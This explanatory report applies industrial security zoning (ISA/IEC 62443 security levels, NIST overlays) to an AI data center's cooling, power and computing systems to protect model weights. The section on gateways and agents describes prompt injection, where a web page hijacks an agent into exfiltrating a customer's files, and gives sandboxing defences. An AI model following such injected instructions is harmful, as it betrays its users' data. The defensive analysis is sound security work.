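An SL-T is a vector of seven numbers, one level for each foundational requirement. Each number has five possible values, so there are 5⁷ = 78,125 possible vectors. Many pairs of vectors cannot be ranked. For example, a zone with 3 for integrity and 1 for confidentiality is neither above nor below a zone with the reverse. The vector therefore avoids the problems caused by giving a system a single rank for both secrecy and trust.

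The series has had difficulty explaining how a team should get from a list of threats to seven numbers. In 2015 the committee circulated a draft of part 3-2 with a sample calculation. The team scored the likelihood (L) and impact (I) of each threat from 1 to 5 and multiplied them to get the risk:

R = L × I

The draft took 4 as the tolerable risk and derived the target level from the formula

SL-T = min(4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋)

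The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A burst boiler has a critical impact, scored 5. If the team thinks an attack that causes one is only remotely likely, scored 1, then R is 5 and the target level is 1. A fault that briefly dims the operators' display has a trivial impact, but if it is certain to occur, its R is also 5 and it gets the same target level. Level 1 protects only against casual or accidental violations, so the boiler would be open to a deliberate attack.

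Braband's main objection in 2016 was that the scores are only ranks. A score of 4 is worse than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying scores has no defined meaning. He showed that with similar scoring methods, two threats with the same score can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand. The formula also gives one number where the standard requires seven, and it measures a reduction in risk, whereas part 3-3 defines the levels by type of attacker.

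The draft failed its vote, and the committee started again. In the 2020 edition, the risk matrices are examples in an annex, and owners do not have to use them. Braband acknowledged that the 2015 draft had also called its matrix an example, but he thought the committee meant it as a blueprint. A company that uses its own multiplying matrix in step five can still run into the same problem. Braband also argued in 2017 that likelihoods are hard to estimate, because targeted attacks do not happen at random and the discovery of one new vulnerability can change the odds immediately. This is a serious difficulty for an AI operator, whose worst threats are rare, deliberate attacks by capable adversaries.

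Braband's alternative avoids arithmetic. The team starts with level 1 for everything, looks at each threat that is still unacceptable, and raises only the requirements that would help against it. After each change, it checks the other threats again. For the boiler house's control zone, this might go as follows:

- A criminal with ordinary tools and a stolen office password could log in and close the feedwater valve. The team raises IAC, UC and RDF to 2.
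- Someone who understands boiler controls could alter the controller's program so that the display shows a normal water level while the boiler empties. The team raises SI to 3.
- A flood of network traffic could cut off the operators' display. The team raises RA to 2.

Confidentiality stays at 1, because the boiler's readings are hardly secret, and the team decides that level 1 is enough for TRE. The result is:

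SL-T(boiler control zone) = (IAC 2, UC 2, SI 3, DC 1, RDF 2, TRE 1, RA 2)

These numbers are judgments, and another team might raise IAC to 3 as well, since a skilled attacker would probably try the login first. Setting everything to 3 would be simpler, but Braband points out that encrypting all the data in a safety system can complicate testing and maintenance. A zone that held model weights would need a very different vector, with confidentiality and restricted data flow at or near the highest level.

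### What the equipment can do and what the zone achieves

The standard defines two other kinds of level besides the target. The capability level (SL-C) is the highest that a product or system can reach if engineers configure it correctly. The achieved level (SL-A) is the level that the finished zone provides. A firewall with an SL-C of 3 for authentication may achieve much less if its installer leaves the factory password in place.

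Old equipment often has a capability below the target. If the boiler's controller uses Modbus, which cannot check who sent a command, it cannot reach level 2 for authentication on its own, so the owner has to compensate elsewhere. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026) handles such controllers by moving the identity check to the conduit, so users must prove who they are before they reach the zone. This does not help against an intruder who is already inside the zone. Cisco notes that the series recommends keeping authentication controls within a single zone to a minimum, so an intruder in a large zone can move between many devices.

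### SL-T and SL5 are different scales

People who work on AI security also use the term SL5, which is unrelated to ISA/IEC 62443. The research organization RAND introduced it in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. It is the highest level on RAND's scale and is meant to withstand the most capable states.

RAND's scale concerns the theft of weights, while an SL-T covers whatever is in the zone and consists of seven separate target levels. A zone could have a target of 4 for availability and 1 for confidentiality, which might be reasonable for a boiler but would be disastrous for model weights. An SL-T of 4 is also not one step below SL5. The level 4 attacker has extensive resources and high motivation, but the definition does not mention states, and the specialist skills it describes are in industrial control systems. Meeting level 4 throughout therefore does not show that an operator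 has reached SL5.

### Restricted data flow

The fifth foundational requirement is the one that turns a zone plan into working barriers. Part 3-3 divides it into four system requirements.

Under system requirement 5.1, network segmentation, the owner splits the control network into parts that match the zones and separates it from other networks. According to Cisco, the owner can also use these divisions to disconnect one part from another during an attack.

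System requirement 5.2, zone boundary protection, covers the control of traffic entering or leaving a zone. Trend Micro explains that the series adds "requirement enhancements" to the basic requirements to reach particular levels. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-5*, a checklist for the matching network device requirements in part 4-2, lists three for zone boundaries. The first is to deny traffic by default. The second, "island mode", lets the owner cut all traffic across the boundary while the zone keeps running. The third, "fail close", makes a boundary device block traffic if its protection fails. With fail close, a broken firewall in the boiler house would stop the production records but not the feedwater control, because the sensor, controller and valve are all on the same side of the firewall.

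System requirement 5.3 restricts general-purpose messages between people. Operators should not read email or use social media from the control zone, because an attacker can send them a malicious link or file. System requirement 5.4, application partitioning, extends this separation to software. If the operators' display and the records database run on one server, their developers should keep them separate so that the owner can still protect them as parts of different zones.

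These requirements are less helpful when two zones have different levels. Braband suggests an encrypted tunnel between zones with similar requirements, and filters or one-way connections between zones with different ones. An engineer still has to decide which filter is strong enough to connect a zone with an integrity target of 3 to one with a target of 1. *Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* (2026) argues for more detailed guidance on the architecture and implementation of zones, and especially of conduits. It gives principles for building conduits and a flow chart for connecting zones whose levels may differ. The lack of detailed guidance matters for an AI facility because its main traffic has to cross between zones with different levels.

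Medam and Quinelato also note that security levels "do not by themselves select a rule" for the firewall. Suppose the boiler house's records server needs feedwater readings from the controller. A target of 2 for restricted data flow indicates what kind of attacker the boundary should withstand, but not which messages it should let through. If the engineer permits all Modbus traffic from the server, an intruder on the server can also close the valve, because Modbus carries commands as well as read requests.

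Medam and Quinelato solve this with two separate decisions. A check under IAC establishes who is connecting, and a rule under UC limits the connection to certain commands, such as reading a value but not changing it. They tried the approach on an imagined car factory whose suppliers have remote access. They derived 24 security goals from 37 threats, then wrote 23 access rules that covered 11 of the 13 goals in scope. Across this example and a second one on battery storage, three of their rules had no equivalent in the standards they consulted. The exercise shows that engineers can trace a rule back to a threat. It doesn't show how well the rules would stop an intruder, because all of them were derived by hand and on paper.

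## How well do the industrial models fit an AI data center's power and cooling controls?

Power and cooling are the easiest parts of an AI facility to fit into the industrial models because their controls are industrial control systems. Pumps push coolant through the racks, chillers remove the heat, switchgear distributes electricity, and generators and batteries take over when the grid fails. Controllers read sensors and send commands to this equipment, often over the same protocols used in a boiler house. Unlike in the computing systems, data volume falls at higher Purdue levels, and false commands are a bigger concern than data leaks.

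### From chillers to cameras

Cisco (2026), which sells network equipment for these systems, has published a map that sorts a data center's OT into six domains and places each on the Purdue levels. In condensed form:

| Domain | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power delivery | Breakers, transformers, switchgear | Protective relays, power meters | Electrical monitoring system |
| Generation and storage | Generators, batteries, fuel systems | Generator and battery controllers | Generator and battery management |
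| Cooling and water | Chillers, cooling towers, pumps, coolant distribution units | Chiller controllers, motor drives, pump controls | Plant and loop management |
| Data hall | Rack power distribution, temperature and leak sensors | Power distribution controls, sensor gateways | Equipment management for the hall |
| Building management | Dampers, valves, sensors | Room and air-handling controllers | Building management server |
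| Physical security | Cameras, card readers, locks | Door controllers, video gateways | Security console |

All six domains share the site operations systems at level 3, a DMZ at level 3.5 and the corporate network at levels 4 and 5.

The coolant distribution unit (CDU), the newest of these machines, transfers heat from the server racks to the chillers, as Schulz and Ye (2026) explain in *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System*. A closed loop carries coolant through metal plates on the chips, and a heat exchanger in the CDU passes heat from that coolant to the chillers' water, which stays outside the servers.

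A coolant distribution unit (CDU) is easy to place on a Purdue level, but it is harder to decide which team is responsible for it. With air cooling, the facilities staff deliver cold air to the front of the rack and the IT staff look after everything behind it. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, warn that liquid cooling removes this division because facility equipment delivers coolant directly to the electronics. Responsibility is one of IEC's criteria for grouping assets into zones, so the operator should settle who approves changes to a CDU before drawing a zone boundary around it.

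### A zone list

Purdue levels separate a pump controller from the office network, but they do not separate it from a battery controller, which is also at level 1. Cisco therefore recommends dividing each domain into zones as well. In CyberScoop's *Why ‘secure-by-design’ systems are non-negotiable in the AI era*, Jeffrey Knight of the security firm InfraShield also recommends separating building management, generators, batteries and the equipment that protects the grid connection. With IEC's rule that safety systems need their own zone, an operator could start from this list:

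| Zone | Contents | How to divide it further |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant loops | CDUs, pumps, valves and their controllers | By data hall |
| Chiller plant | Chillers, cooling towers, plant management | By independent group of chillers |
| Electrical distribution | Switchgear, relays, meters, monitoring system | By independent power path |
| Grid connection | Protective relays and gateways to the utility | By substation |
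| Generators | Generators, fuel systems and their controllers | By generator plant |
| Batteries | Batteries, backup power supplies and their controllers | By independent power path |
| Data hall equipment | Rack power distribution, temperature and leak sensors | By data hall |
| Building services | Air handling, lighting, building management server | By building |
| Physical security | Cameras, door controllers, locks | Video apart from access control |
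| Safety | Fire detection and suppression | By building |
| Facility operations | Level 3 servers that collect data from the other zones | Vendor access apart from records |

The further divisions should follow the facility's backup arrangements. Engineers install two pumps or two power paths so that one can fail without stopping the servers, but an intruder who can reach both controllers can stop both. Meta's buildings each have four data halls, which Ardestani and colleagues describe as separate failure domains. If the example facility has the same layout, each hall contains 57 racks, and giving each hall its own zone makes it harder for an intruder in one hall's cooling controls to reach those in the other three.

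Existing products do not always match such a list. According to NIST, building automation systems manage heating, lighting, access control and fire alarms, which belong to three different zones here. Separating fire protection is worth the extra work, because a fire in 2021 destroyed an OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg. Cisco advises keeping data hall equipment off the servers' management network, but NVIDIA's reference designs connect the racks' power equipment to it. An operator who follows NVIDIA's designs needs a filter between the power equipment and the servers.

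Some zones have to communicate even when a firewall fails. For example, generators must start when the switchgear detects a power cut, but a firewall between them that fails closed would block the start signal. A dedicated wire for that signal avoids the problem.

### From a vendor's laptop to a coolant pump

Suppose a criminal steals the password of an engineer who services the CDUs remotely. On a network that follows Cisco's levels, the intruder would have to take these steps:

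1. Log in to the remote access gateway in the DMZ at level 3.5.
2. Open a session on a server in the facility operations zone at level 3.
3. Reach the software that manages the coolant loops at level 2.
4. Send a new speed to the pump's motor drive at level 1.
5. At level 0, the pump slows or stops.

The operator can stop the intruder at several of these steps. If the gateway requires a second proof of identity, the stolen password alone is not enough to get through. Cisco recommends giving each manufacturer access only to the equipment it services, and only for an approved period. It also recommends recording the session. An intruder who hijacks an approved session can still change a pump's speed, because a service engineer may legitimately need to do so. The operator can reduce this risk by making remote sessions read-only until someone on site approves a change, and by setting a minimum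 speed that no remote session can alter.

These defenses don't help if the vendor has another way in. Insane Cyber's *The Data Center Operator's BMS Exposure Playbook* describes facility systems as coming from different vendors, each with its own remote access tool. If one of these tools is installed directly on the loop management server, an intruder can use it to get from the internet to step 3 without passing through the DMZ.

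Exposure figures suggest that such openings are common in buildings generally. Claroty, which sells security products for these systems, analyzed more than 467,000 building management and automation systems in 529 organizations for a 2025 report. It looked for known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers have already used, and for insecure connections to the internet. It found that:

- 75% of the organizations had building management devices with such flaws.
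- 69% had devices with flaws that criminals had used in ransomware attacks.
- 51% had devices with such flaws, including ones linked to ransomware, that were also insecurely connected to the internet.

These percentages count organizations, which averaged about 880 devices each. An organization with one vulnerable device counts the same as one with hundreds, so the figures do not show how likely a given CDU is to be vulnerable. The sample includes shops, hotels, hospitals and factories as well as data centers. Insane Cyber, another security vendor, reports the first figure as "75% of data centers", which the sample does not support.

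### When the coolant stops

Liquid-cooled servers leave operators little time to respond when cooling fails. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia) describes a 2017 experiment that switched off both pumps of a liquid-cooled rack and measured how long its processors took to throttle, or slow themselves to limit their temperature. Processors rated at 160 watts, running at full load, throttled after 23 seconds with coolant at 45°C and after 34 seconds at 20°C. At a quarter of full load, they took 56 and 82 seconds respectively. Switching off only one pump left about 68% of the flow, so an attacker would need to reach both.

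Today's accelerators produce much more heat. At Meta's site, Ardestani and colleagues settled on a limit of 1,020 W per accelerator. If a chip and its cooling plate can absorb the same amount of heat before throttling, the time is inversely proportional to the power:

t ≈ 23 s × (160 W / 1,020 W) ≈ 3.6 s

The same calculation for 20°C coolant gives 5.3 seconds. These are rough estimates, since a modern accelerator is larger than a 2017 processor and its cooling plate probably absorbs more heat. Equipment suppliers, which have an interest in stressing the danger, give similar or shorter times. In *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers*, written for the cooling equipment supplier Schneider Electric, McGlocklin (2026) says that dense AI systems reach critical temperatures "in seconds". *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*, from Vertiv, which sells backup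 power for CDUs, gives less than one second for a high-power chip. By comparison, ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and cooling engineers, gives time constants of 5 to 10 minutes for air-cooled servers.

When cooling stops, throttling or an automatic shutdown usually saves the chips, so the main loss is computing time. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design in which six racks share a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The example facility would need 38 CDUs, and stopping one would affect 432 accelerators, or 2.6% of the total. Zones can protect the other 222 racks from the intruder, but a synchronized training job spread over the whole facility would still stop until the operator restarted it from a checkpoint without the six affected racks.

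No one can diagnose an attack and restart a pump in four seconds, so the response has to be automatic. It should not depend on a network the attacker may control. Electronic Design's *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* describes protection logic that reacts quickly to a loss of flow or a high component temperature. This logic should run beside the pump, with settings that remote sessions cannot change. Older CDUs may need more work. Data Center Post reports that in some first-generation models, a single valve, pump or controller can shut down the whole loop.

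For the coolant loops, a plausible target under ISA/IEC 62443 is:

SL-T(coolant loops) = (IAC 3, UC 3, SI 3, DC 1, RDF 3, TRE 2, RA 3)

This target is higher than the boiler house's on every requirement except integrity, which is already 3, and confidentiality, which stays at 1. It is higher because an expensive AI facility is likely to attract more skilled attackers. The numbers are still a judgment, but the industrial method gives sensible results here.

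### Training and the power supply

The industrial models fit less well where the computing load affects the power equipment. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a synchronized training job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts (MW) while calculating and 7 MW while communicating, and switch between the two in milliseconds. Scaled to the example facility's 16,384 accelerators, the load would swing between about 11.5 and 2.3 MW.

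Power plants cannot follow such changes. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grid operator in Alberta, Canada, lets large loads change by at most 10 MW per minute, while Denmark's allows up to 60. At those rates, a 9.2 MW swing would have to take about 55 seconds in Alberta and 9 in Denmark. The data center therefore has to smooth the load on site, and the method it uses determines what the computing and power zones have to exchange.

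Meta's engineers tried to smooth the load in software. Their program runs meaningless calculations whenever an accelerator would otherwise be idle, which can draw nearly 800 W per accelerator. On a training cluster covering the whole site, it removed the power swings from training and slowed the application by less than 3%. The engineers had considered triggering the program from power readings, but the readings arrived too slowly. The program needs no connection to the power equipment, and researchers can switch it on with one setting in the job's software environment. Protection for the electrical system therefore depends on a setting in the computing zone, where an intruder could turn it off, or a researcher could do so by mistake.

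Jensen and colleagues instead propose a hardware unit, EasyRider, that sits between a rack and the power supply. Electrical filters absorb the fastest changes in load, and a battery covers the slower ones. The unit senses the load locally and smooths sudden changes over 30 seconds or more, without waiting for the training software or a network message. Software only manages the battery's charge over longer periods. The team tested a prototype rated at 10 kilowatts (kW), far smaller than a modern AI rack, so the design still needs a full-scale trial. It is the better option for zoning because a compromised job scheduler cannot disable the smoothing.

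### The conduit between power and computing

Even with hardware smoothing, operators have a reason to connect the two sides, because they want to use all the electricity they have paid for. Meta's system does this by adjusting the accelerators' power limits. Its control program, Dimmer, relies on readings from the facility's meters, which a separate system collects over industrial protocols, including Modbus and BACnet, as often as every 3 seconds for critical equipment. Dimmer averages power over 7 seconds and begins to reduce the accelerators' limits when the load approaches 97% of what the equipment can carry. It also uses information from the job scheduler to protect large training jobs from unnecessary slowdowns.

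Dimmer reads from the power equipment but sends commands only to the servers. The boundary around the electrical zones can therefore allow read requests and block every command. The traffic is also light enough to inspect. If the example facility needs 30 MW, it has at least 150 panels of the 197.5 kW size Meta uses. Reading each one every 3 seconds produces about 50 readings per second. Delays of up to about a second are normal in Meta's system, so an ordinary firewall would not slow it noticeably.

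False readings are a greater danger than false commands on this link. A falsely high reading can slow jobs long after it ends. In Meta's test, which also used an artificially low power limit, a one-minute surge led Dimmer to limit lower-priority jobs for a further six minutes. If a reading is falsely low, Dimmer will not act, and a main switchboard running 15% over its limit can trip within 60 seconds. Meta's servers return to a safe power limit if Dimmer stops sending a regular heartbeat signal. This protects against a crash but not against false readings, because Dimmer would keep sending the heartbeat while acting on them. The operator could compare the panel meters with the racks' own power supplies, which measure the same load independently, and return the servers to the safe limit when the two disagree.

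Some designs would also send information from the computing side to the cooling controls. The proposal in which six racks share a CDU would set each rack's coolant flow according to the jobs it is running. A false job description could then deprive a busy rack of coolant. Cooling by job may save pumping energy, but it gives the computing side influence over equipment that can fail within seconds.

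A conduit for all these exchanges would need separate rules for each kind of message:

| Message | From | To | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Meters | Power controller | Allow read requests only |
| Power limits | Power controller | Servers | Accept only values within a safe range, and return to a safe limit if the heartbeat stops |
| Expected heat | Job scheduler | Cooling controller | Treat as advice, with a minimum flow set at the CDU |

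The computing systems don't need to operate breakers, relays or generators, so the conduit should block those commands. The power controller needs its own zone between the computing and electrical systems, since whoever controls it can slow every accelerator in the building. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's software interface already lets higher-level controllers read and limit each GPU's power, so the operator has to restrict who can use it. Confidentiality also matters more here than in most OT, because detailed power readings can reveal when a training run starts or stops.

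Even a perfect conduit leaves the power line open as a connection. In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that coordinated computing jobs can disturb the grid, and *Bit2Watt* (2026) describes a similar risk from customers without special access. No firewall can block these disturbances, because the jobs send no messages to the power equipment. Alexakis and colleagues propose looking for the pattern in power readings and changing the jobs' timing, which gives the operator another reason to let readings cross the boundary.

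### Official guidance

NIST has not yet published guidance for an AI data center's power and cooling controls. The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson covers the computing environment and leaves those controls, the building, the supply chain and staff to a "correlative initiative". NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 25. It also included OT among the topics of its July workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*.

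NIST is also revising SP 800-82, its general guide to OT security. NIST's January *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed more guidance on particular kinds of OT, with building automation as the first example. NIST's OT team later said it expected to release a draft for comment before the end of the year. As of early December 2026, neither that draft nor the separate guidance for AI data centers appears to have come out.

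Until they do, operators can use SP 800-82 Revision 3 and ISA/IEC 62443 for most of their power and cooling controls. The link between job schedulers and power equipment is more likely to be overlooked because it spans NIST's two projects. A team may trust the meter readings if it secures only the servers, or never examine the program that acts on them if it secures only the power equipment.

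## What would a zone plan for the computing side look like?

An operator can base zones for the computing side on those already drawn for supercomputers, which also have thousands of servers working on one job over a fast network. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four functional zones, each a part of the machine defined by what it does. The July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson keeps the four zones and adapts them to AI.

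### Four functional zones

NIST sets out its rules for who may enter each zone in an overlay, which adapts NIST's general catalog of security controls to one kind of system. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) is the draft overlay for supercomputers. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), published in May, contains 60 adapted controls. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests the same approach for AI training clusters.

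| Functional zone | Job on a supercomputer | Who may enter, in the draft overlay | What changes in an AI facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Logins, web portals, data transfers | All authorized users and administrators | An AI gateway also takes requests from customers |
| Computing | Runs large jobs | Administrators, and users on servers the scheduler has assigned to them | Accelerators fill the servers, which train models and answer questions |
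| Data storage | Keeps users' data | Administrators only; users reach their files from other zones | Models join the data, and some of it comes from or goes to outside systems |
| Management | Configures machines, schedules jobs, collects logs | Administrators only | Monitoring grows, and covers customers' requests |

Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. In 2024, Guo and colleagues recommended several separate physical networks inside the system, each connecting only the machines that need it. One is reserved for administrators, another connects users from the access zone to the computing servers, and a fast network connects computing to storage.

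At least one AI supercomputer follows this plan. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* (2024) describes Isambard-AI, a British national machine in Bristol. Its designers separated the access, management and computing zones physically and logically, and in some cases added finer divisions.

The access zone changes most in the AI version. On a supercomputer it serves a known group of researchers, but an AI facility may open it to the public. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to log customers' requests and the model's answers, partly to detect distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model to imitate its answers. A firewall cannot recognize distillation because each message looks like an ordinary customer's.

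Storage also becomes less isolated. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model looks up company documents or a live database before it answers, and those sources are often in an office system or a cloud. Training data arrives through data transfer nodes, which are servers designed to move large files. Guo and Tomlinson want security monitoring on these nodes because the traffic is continuous and comes from many sources.

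### Grouping by job and grouping by risk

Functional zones are a good inventory of what the machine does, but they can group assets with very different security needs. The data storage zone may hold public web text alongside checkpoints. Both need protection against tampering, but only the checkpoints also need protection against theft. Under ISA/IEC 62443, assets in a zone share security requirements, so the two belong in different zones.

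Guo and Tomlinson come close to this when they call for operators to categorize raw data, intermediate data and models by security requirement, but their architecture doesn't give the weights their own zone. The overlay also starts with NIST's "moderate" baseline of controls for the whole supercomputer, then adjusts it zone by zone. The 2025 draft treats all four zones as "one unified system component" in its rule on internal connections. That is reasonable for a shared research machine, but it leaves an AI operator to decide which internal boundaries should stop a thief.

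### Ten zones for the example facility

The following illustrative plan applies the ISA/IEC 62443 steps to the example facility, though another team could reasonably draw it differently. In this example, the facility also has a few racks for inference (running a finished model to answer questions), which serve an earlier model to the public.

The system under consideration is everything that computes, stores data or manages the servers. The office network and the power and cooling zones are outside its perimeter. The perimeter has five kinds of access point: the office link, the customers' link, the connection for outside data and software, the internet connection for AI agents, and the link from the power controller. Without defenses, an intruder on any server could copy the 2 TB of weights, secretly alter them or stop the training run. AI companies are unlikely to tolerate the theft of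 their weights, so the team will probably need a detailed risk assessment.

| Zone | Contents | Worst outcome | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher access | Login servers, portal for submitting programs | An intruder runs programs as a researcher | Research platform team |
| Public gateway | AI gateway, customer accounts | An intruder reads customers' questions and attacks the inference servers | Product team |
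| Data staging | Data transfer nodes, checks on incoming data and software | Malicious code or data passes as approved | Data team |
| Agent sandbox | Isolated machines where AI agents browse and run code | A hijacked agent sends out a customer's files | Product team |
| Datasets | Approved training data | Hidden changes spoil later models | Data team |
| Weights | Checkpoints and finished models | Theft of every model the company has stored | Model security team |
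| Training | 16,384 accelerators, training fabric | Theft or hidden sabotage of the newest model | Training team |
| Inference | Racks that serve the public model | Theft of that model | Product team |
| Monitoring | Logs, alerts, analysis tools | An intruder erases the evidence of an attack | Security operations |
| Management | Job scheduler, configuration servers, BMCs | Control of every server | Infrastructure team |

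This plan splits NIST's access zone into four zones and each of the other three into two. The weights and the training servers have different owners because the training team is under pressure to keep the run going and should not be able to loosen the rules on copying checkpoints by itself.

All 16,384 accelerators share one zone because they exchange data constantly during training. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) uses a broader grouping that puts every system that needs direct access to the weights in an isolated Weight Enclave.

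### The permitted conduits

The operator denies everything by default and then permits these conduits:

| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | Researcher access | Logins and new programs |
| Researcher access | Management | Job requests, to the scheduler only |
| Training | Researcher access | Error curves and test results |
| Internet | Data staging | Data and software, over connections opened from inside |
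| Data staging | Datasets | Data that has passed the checks |
| Data staging | Management | Software and firmware that have passed the checks |
| Datasets | Training | Training data, read-only |
| Training | Weights, and back | Saving and restoring checkpoints |
| Weights | Inference | Models approved for release |
| Customers | Public gateway, and back | Questions and answers |
| Public gateway | Inference, and back | Questions and answers that have passed the filters |
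| Inference | Agent sandbox, and back | Agents' commands and the results |
| Agent sandbox | Internet, and back | Web pages and outside databases |
| Management | All other zones | Job starts, settings, updates |
| All other zones | Monitoring | Logs |
| Monitoring | Office network | Alerts to security staff |
| Power controller | Training and inference | Power limits within a safe range |

The plan's ten zones can form 45 pairs, and conduits connect 24 of them. Of those 24 pairs, 17 include the management or monitoring zone. The other eight zones can form 28 pairs, but only seven have a conduit. For instance, an intruder in the datasets zone has no direct route to the inference servers or the researchers' login machines.

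The table has no conduit from the weights to the office network, so researchers could not keep a model on their own computers. That would be a change for some companies, since weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. By the logic of ISA/IEC 62443, such a laptop needs the same protection as the checkpoint store, which is hard to provide for a computer that people carry outside the office.

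Researchers have to see the results of their experiments, so the training zone needs a conduit to send them out. This conduit looks harmless but is one of the more dangerous ones, because a malicious program could disguise pieces of the model as test results. An error curve is only a list of numbers, so the operator can restrict the conduit to a few simple formats and hold anything else for review.

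### Targets for three zones

The team now sets a target security level (SL-T) for each zone by starting every requirement at 1 and raising those that would help against a threat. IEC defines levels 3 and 4 by skills "specific to control systems", which the team has to read as skills specific to AI clusters. The numbers below are judgments:

SL-T(weights) = (IAC 4, UC 4, SI 4, DC 4, RDF 4, TRE 3, RA 3)

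SL-T(training) = (IAC 4, UC 4, SI 3, DC 4, RDF 4, TRE 3, RA 2)

SL-T(management) = (IAC 4, UC 4, SI 4, DC 3, RDF 4, TRE 4, RA 3)

The main threat to the weights is a well-funded group that steals an administrator's account and copies the models. This threat justifies a target of 4 for authentication (IAC), use control (UC), confidentiality (DC) and restricted data flow (RDF). Response to events (TRE) is set at 3 because it helps less against theft, since a single port can send the whole model in 40 seconds and the operator cannot recall a stolen copy. Integrity (SI) is set at 4 because a hidden change to a stored model could carry over into every model built from it. The integrity target is easier to meet than it looks because a finished checkpoint never has to change. The operator can record its hash, a short digital fingerprint, and check the file against it before each use.

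The training zone holds the model weights in memory and faces the same thieves as the weights zone, so five of its seven security level targets match that zone's. Its integrity target can be slightly lower because the operator can return to an earlier checkpoint if someone sabotages the run. Its availability (RA) target is 2 because hardware failures interrupt large training runs anyway. This reasoning only holds while the checkpoints survive, so the weights zone has an availability target of 3.

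The management zone holds passwords and keys, which the operator can replace after a theft, so its confidentiality target is 3. Its integrity target is 4 because malicious firmware could undermine every other zone. Management also has few legitimate users, which makes an unusual command easier to spot and a high target for response more realistic. The draft overlay likewise gives management the highest priority for detailed logs, followed by access, storage and finally computing. An AI operator has reason to move computing up that list, because the computing servers hold the weights. Logging everything on 16,384 accelerators may cost too much, but the operator can log the training zone's few conduits in detail.

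Existing clusters would probably fall well short of the target for training. Guo and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that RDMA traffic may bypass the operating system's protections. In the 2025 draft, Guo and colleagues allow users to move between servers without repeating a two-step login, and accept that encrypting internal traffic may be impractical. An intruder inside the training zone would therefore meet few obstacles. The operator has to compensate at the conduits, as the boiler house's owner does for the old controller.

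### Gateways and agents

The AI gateway is one of four parts of this plan that are likely to cause arguments during the detailed assessment. Guo and Tomlinson put it in the access zone but note that it may also run in the computing zone, for example to serve AI agents. Either zone suits the gateway's function, but the risks are very different because the gateway has to process text from strangers. If it runs in the computing zone, an intruder who breaks into it will be in the same zone as the inference servers, which hold model weights.

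In the illustrative plan, the gateway has its own zone wherever its hardware is. If agents inside the facility also need a gateway, the operator can run a second one for them, so that a customer who exploits a flaw in the first does not immediately expose internal traffic.

Agents are harder to place in a zone because they need the model weights but also read web pages that anyone could have written. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as opening web pages or running code, and uses the results to choose the next action. A page can contain text that tricks the agent into following instructions from the page's author instead of its user, an attack called prompt injection. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) points out that checking an agent's identity does not solve this, because a correctly authenticated agent can still be hijacked by what it reads.

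The operator can split the agent between two zones. The model runs in the inference zone and can only request actions, which a sandbox in the other zone carries out. If a hostile page causes the agent to download a malicious program, the program runs on a machine that has no weights and that the operator erases after the task. Even with this split, a hijacked agent can upload a customer's files from the sandbox to a website, so each sandbox should contain only the files its task requires.

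Guo and Tomlinson count agents among the possible insiders, which matters most when a company's own agents write training programs. The plan has no conduit from the agent sandbox to researcher access, so an agent that has just read the open web cannot submit a job to the training cluster. A company that wants agents to research a method online and then test it would have to add that conduit, and any web page an agent read could then influence a program running beside the weights. A safer arrangement is to have the first agent write a proposal, which a person reviews before a second agent with no internet access writes the program.

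### Checkpoints are weights

A checkpoint serves as a temporary backup, but it carries the same risk as the model itself. If the example facility saved one every hour of a 30-day run and kept them all, it would have 720 copies, or at least 1,440 TB. The operator can reduce the number of copies by deleting old checkpoints, but the training team will want to keep some in case it discovers a problem that began weeks earlier.

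Checkpoints are also stored outside the zone meant for them. Supercomputers often write them first to a burst buffer, a fast temporary store that may be inside the computing server, and move them to the main storage later. The server's disks are in the training zone, so a technician who removes a faulty server may be carrying part of the model. The operator needs a rule for erasing the disks before anyone removes the server.

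The weights need their own storage servers, which only the training and inference zones and a few administrators can reach. A separate folder would be a weak boundary. Guo and colleagues explain that on most supercomputers, a file system's access rules are enforced by the operating systems of the machines that connect to it. A rogue machine that connects can therefore control all the data on the file system.

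Even then, the separation from training is only partial. Guo and colleagues found that administrators' privileges on storage generally cannot be separated effectively from those on the computers it serves. Depending on the configuration, someone with full control of one computing server may have full control of all of them.

A boundary is still worthwhile because the training zone only needs to save new checkpoints and read recent ones from the current run. Many AI facilities use object storage, which makes this limit fairly simple to enforce because it has only two basic operations, storing an object and fetching one. The conduit can let the training zone store new objects but never replace old ones, and fetch objects only from the current run. An intruder in the training zone could then steal the newest model but not the company's earlier ones, and could not destroy the checkpoints needed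 for recovery.

### The zone that reaches everything

The management zone has a conduit to every other zone, so a plan that fully protects the weights from researchers and customers can still expose them through the management zone. The team cannot remove these conduits because someone has to repair and update the servers, but it can divide the management zone into smaller zones.

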